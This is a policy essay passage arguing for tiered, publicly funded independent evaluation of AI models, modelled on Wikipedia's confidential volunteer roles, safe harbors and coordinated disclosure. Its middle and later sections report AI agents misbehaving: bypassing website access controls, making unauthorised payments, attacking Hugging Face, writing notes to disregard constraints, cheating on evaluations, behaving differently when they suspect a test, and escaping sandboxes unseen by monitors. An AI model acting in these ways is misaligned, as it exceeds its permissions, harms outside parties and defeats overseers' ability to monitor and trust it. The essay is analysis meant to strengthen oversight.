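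Hosting cost about $3.5 million in the year to June 2025, a small part of the budget, and critics bring this up when the Foundation asks readers for money. The latest dispute, described in IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026), was about reserves that would cover about 19 months of spending. The Foundation replied that infrastructure, security and automated traffic also cost money. With these reserves, Wikipedia seems to be in no immediate danger, but the hosting bill understates the cost of running it because it leaves out the engineers and lawyers.

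In 2024, the Indian news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation in Delhi over the Wikipedia article about ANI and sought the identities of editors who had worked on it. Few volunteers could afford to fight such a case, and appearing in court would have revealed who they were. The Foundation's staff also handle emergencies, such as a threat of violence posted on a talk page.

Garrido-Merchán points out that somebody has to host a shared dataset, document it and defend its license. Wikipedia's readers fund such work through donations. The AI Incident Database has far fewer readers and is still looking for sponsors.

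### Volunteers who keep secrets

Volunteers do some of Wikipedia's confidential work. If someone posts a private person's home address, reverting the edit leaves the address in the page's history. An administrator can delete that version of the page, but other administrators can still read it. A smaller group of volunteers, called oversighters, can suppress the text so that ordinary administrators can't see it.

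The Foundation requires oversighters and checkusers, who can see accounts' network data, to be adults and sign a confidentiality agreement. On English Wikipedia, the Arbitration Committee appoints them. The software records each checkuser lookup, other checkusers can inspect the record, and a separate commission hears complaints about privacy breaches.

An AI project could use the same arrangement for reports that contain personal data or dangerous instructions. It would also need outside review, since a Croatian checkuser allegedly fabricated evidence despite having been vetted. Developers will probably want more than a signature before they share secrets such as the details of an unreleased model, which could be very valuable to a competitor.

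### What outsiders could not have seen

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. Most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

Outsiders had no way to find some of these cases. During one training run, an unreleased version of the Astra model wrote notes 27 times telling itself to disregard its normal constraints and not to be subservient to humans (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The evidence was in OpenAI's training logs.

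Other cases affected people outside OpenAI, who could have seen only part of what happened. One internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The website's operators might have noticed the download, but only OpenAI had the model's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical and then carried on. In another case, in June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out only in September, so having the logs isn't enough unless somebody checks them.

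In one case, safety researchers and journalists reported before OpenAI did that the company's agents had used a page on a German wiki as a message board. Volunteers can therefore catch agents that misbehave in public, especially on sites that volunteers already patrol. OpenAI responded to the report by committing to a framework for publishing such incidents, but the framework is voluntary, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents the company has left out.

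### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators got much more access to evidence after an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

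OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice, first to answer their questions about the data and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts. A volunteer who emails a flaw report can't expect that kind of help.

The investigators still depended on OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine, left earlier incidents in training out of scope, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings, but admits that considering whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. The admission is a good reason to trust METR's honesty, but also not to let developers set the terms of such investigations.

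METR wants future investigators to have more access. According to The Decoder, they would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, developers would also retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

It also matters when evaluators get access. Some outside evaluators have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, while others have had less than a week or no early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a thorough test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access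 as employees. It hopes to fill this role itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still right about timing, because a test that starts shortly before release can't prevent harm that an unreleased model has already done.

### The cost of a long test

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. That is more than a tenth of what Wikipedia spends on hosting in a year, and it doesn't include the investigators' salaries. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

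Testing agents for rare behaviour can also be expensive. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At an assumed $50 a run, that costs $150,000, and the developer may release a new version the following month. Chatbot tests like those at DEF CON in 2023 are far cheaper because each conversation is short.

Someone also has to check how an agent got its result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model may appear to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. A volunteer who can afford the runs but has no time to read them may publish a meaningless score.

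Free credits from the developer would cover these costs, but testers would then depend on the company they are testing. A long-running volunteer project therefore needs at least some computing power that the company doesn't control.

### When a test harms somebody else

Testing agents can be dangerous even when professionals do it. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to find out what an attacker could do with the agents.

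AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security specialists, helped. By 1 October, AISI could resume most evaluations.

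The incident suggests that official evaluators are not always safe. But AISI had people who could investigate what had gone wrong and fix it, whereas a volunteer testing an agent at home might not notice that it had attacked someone. Open projects should therefore run agent tests in sealed environments with fake websites and accounts, and leave tests that need the live internet to organisations that can monitor them.

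### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbors

Volunteers can get into trouble even if their tests harm nobody. A developer's terms of service may forbid getting around its safeguards, which red teamers often have to do. The developer can close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. Testers may also worry about computer-crime law, which in the United States is mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It forbids accessing computers without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias.

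A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes both legal and technical protections. Under the legal safe harbor, developers promise not to sue researchers who follow rules on disclosing what they find. To protect researchers' accounts under the technical one, a university or another trusted body could vouch for them in advance, or the developer could offer a fair appeal against suspensions.

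At the time, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had partial safe harbors for security research, which mainly covered conventional problems, such as a way into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to accept reports of a much wider range of flaws and to protect the people who send them. They also proposed standard report forms and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected.

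Developers can reasonably object that a criminal may claim to be a researcher, since someone who asks a chatbot for bomb instructions to test it looks just like someone who wants a bomb. Clear rules would help, such as a limit on how far a tester may go after finding a flaw and a ban on using real people's data. Registering testers in advance would help more, but it would exclude people who find a dangerous answer by accident, such as a nurse. Developers should protect unregistered people who report promptly and require registration only for tests that would otherwise look like serious misuse.

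Even a generous safe harbor binds only the developer that offers it. If a tester's agent breaks into a hospital's website, the hospital can still sue.

### Findings that can't go on an open page

Computer security has a standard process for handling dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who discovers a security hole reports it privately to the software's maker, and the two agree on a date for publishing it, often about 90 days later, so the maker has time to prepare a fix. If the maker does nothing, the finder can publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. When a hole affects several companies, a coordination center can notify all of them. The 2024 DEF CON event tried a similar process for AI flaws.

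Coordinated disclosure works well for many AI flaws. If a hidden instruction in an email can make an agent forward someone's files, the developer can block the attack before the tester publishes it. But developers can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so publishing details of an attack may endanger users long after the official version is fixed.

Biological findings are harder still to publish safely. Details of a software flaw are of little use to an attacker once the company has fixed it and customers have installed the update, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are still dangerous after the developer has trained its model to refuse. The tester should never publish those instructions, and the project should keep as few copies as possible. It can publish that the model gave dangerous help, how often and under what general conditions it did so,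 and whether the developer's fix worked. Readers then have to trust whoever saw the evidence, so a second qualified group should confirm the findings.

Evaluators need secrecy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's. A developer that sees an evaluator's private questions could train on them, and an evaluator with deep access could leak the model's design. A third party can sometimes satisfy both sides. Apollo Research suggests that an independent organisation could review sensitive material inside the company and publish only its conclusion. This would give the public more assurance than the developer's word, but far less than Wikipedia's readers get, since they can check an article's sources themselves.

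### When models suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. It didn't necessarily behave differently in all of those episodes, but an evaluator who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell whether the model is safe or is behaving well because it suspects a test.

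Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.2% of tasks that it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's runs, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in

*0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.27%*

of them. In 1,000 runs, that is about three failures instead of 20. Running the same test more often won't help, because it will only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

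Ordinary users and most volunteers see only a model's answers, so they are unlikely to detect this. Developers can read more of the model's reasoning and compare how it behaves in tests and in real use. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

Deeper access may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. If a model can do that much thinking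 without writing, its written reasoning may leave out what an investigator most wants to know.

AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a sealed environment meant to limit what they can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

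Open communities have one advantage here because their members use models for real purposes. When a worried parent asks a model for help, the model has fewer signs that it is being tested, and the parent can keep the conversation. Volunteers could collect such conversations with people's consent and look for failures that formal tests missed. The collection would overrepresent dramatic failures, since few people save ordinary answers, and it would not cover models that only the developer's employees can use.

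### Paid evaluators, governments and open communities

The best argument for government institutes and paid evaluators is that they can get access volunteers can't. AISI says it studied more than 30 leading AI systems in two years, and it has tested several before release. Apollo argues that paid organisations can also build up rare skills and use them at several companies. Paid organisations can promise to keep a secret for years and require someone to be on duty when an urgent report arrives.

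But evaluators can give up independence or power in exchange for access. A private evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill may lose its work. AISI doesn't need developers' money, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for them. An institute that relies on cooperation has a reason to be tactful, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may prefer a tactful institute.

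Open communities are harder to influence through contracts, and they notice things that nobody put in an evaluation plan, but they are less useful for judging the company behind a model. Singh and colleagues point out that red teaming in other fields often exposes gaps in an organisation as well as in its technology. Finding out whether OpenAI checks its training logs often enough requires talking to its staff and seeing the logs.

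Secret work with unreleased models should go to paid evaluators, but their conclusions shouldn't be the only ones the public hears. If the evaluators report that a model rarely gives dangerous medical advice and volunteers keep finding real patients who received it, both groups should have to explain the difference.

### Tiers, public money and a duty to answer

One way to combine these groups is to extend Wikipedia's system of confidential roles.

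| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they can see | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Released models and public incidents | Everything except private data and dangerous details |
| Confidential | Vetted volunteers who have signed a confidentiality agreement | Reports too sensitive for the open tier | Whether a finding held up, and how often the failure occurred |
| Embedded | Paid evaluators under fixed contracts | Unreleased models, logs and training records | Their conclusions, and what the developer withheld |

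Some problems take more than one tier to investigate. Suppose several parents report that a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a children's medicine. Volunteers in the open tier repeat the question in different words and find that the model gets it wrong in 12 of 200 attempts. Vetted volunteers handle any medical records in the reports. The embedded evaluators then search the developer's logs and report how many real users received the same advice.

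Public funding could pay for the embedded evaluators and for computing power in the open tier. Ten investigations a year as large as METR's would use about $4 million of model access, slightly more than Wikipedia spends on hosting. Salaries would be extra. A levy on large developers could raise the money without letting any of them choose who receives it. Grants should last several years and come from a body that ministers can't overrule in individual cases. Otherwise, evaluators will depend on a government instead of a company.

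Developers should also have a duty to answer reports of flaws. The law could require them to respond within, say, 30 days to any report that meets a published standard of evidence. They would have to confirm the flaw, dispute it with reasons, or explain why they need more time. Reviewers in the first two tiers would screen reports first, because otherwise developers would face the same flood of submissions that overwhelmed curl. For serious incidents, embedded evaluators should have a legal right to the relevant logs, much as air accident investigators do to a plane's flight recorder.

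A legal duty matters most for the most dangerous findings. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a company that ignores a report risks having the details published. A volunteer who has obtained instructions for a biological weapon can't responsibly threaten to publish them, and the developer knows it. The report should therefore also go to a regulator that can order the developer to restrict the model until it has fixed the problem.
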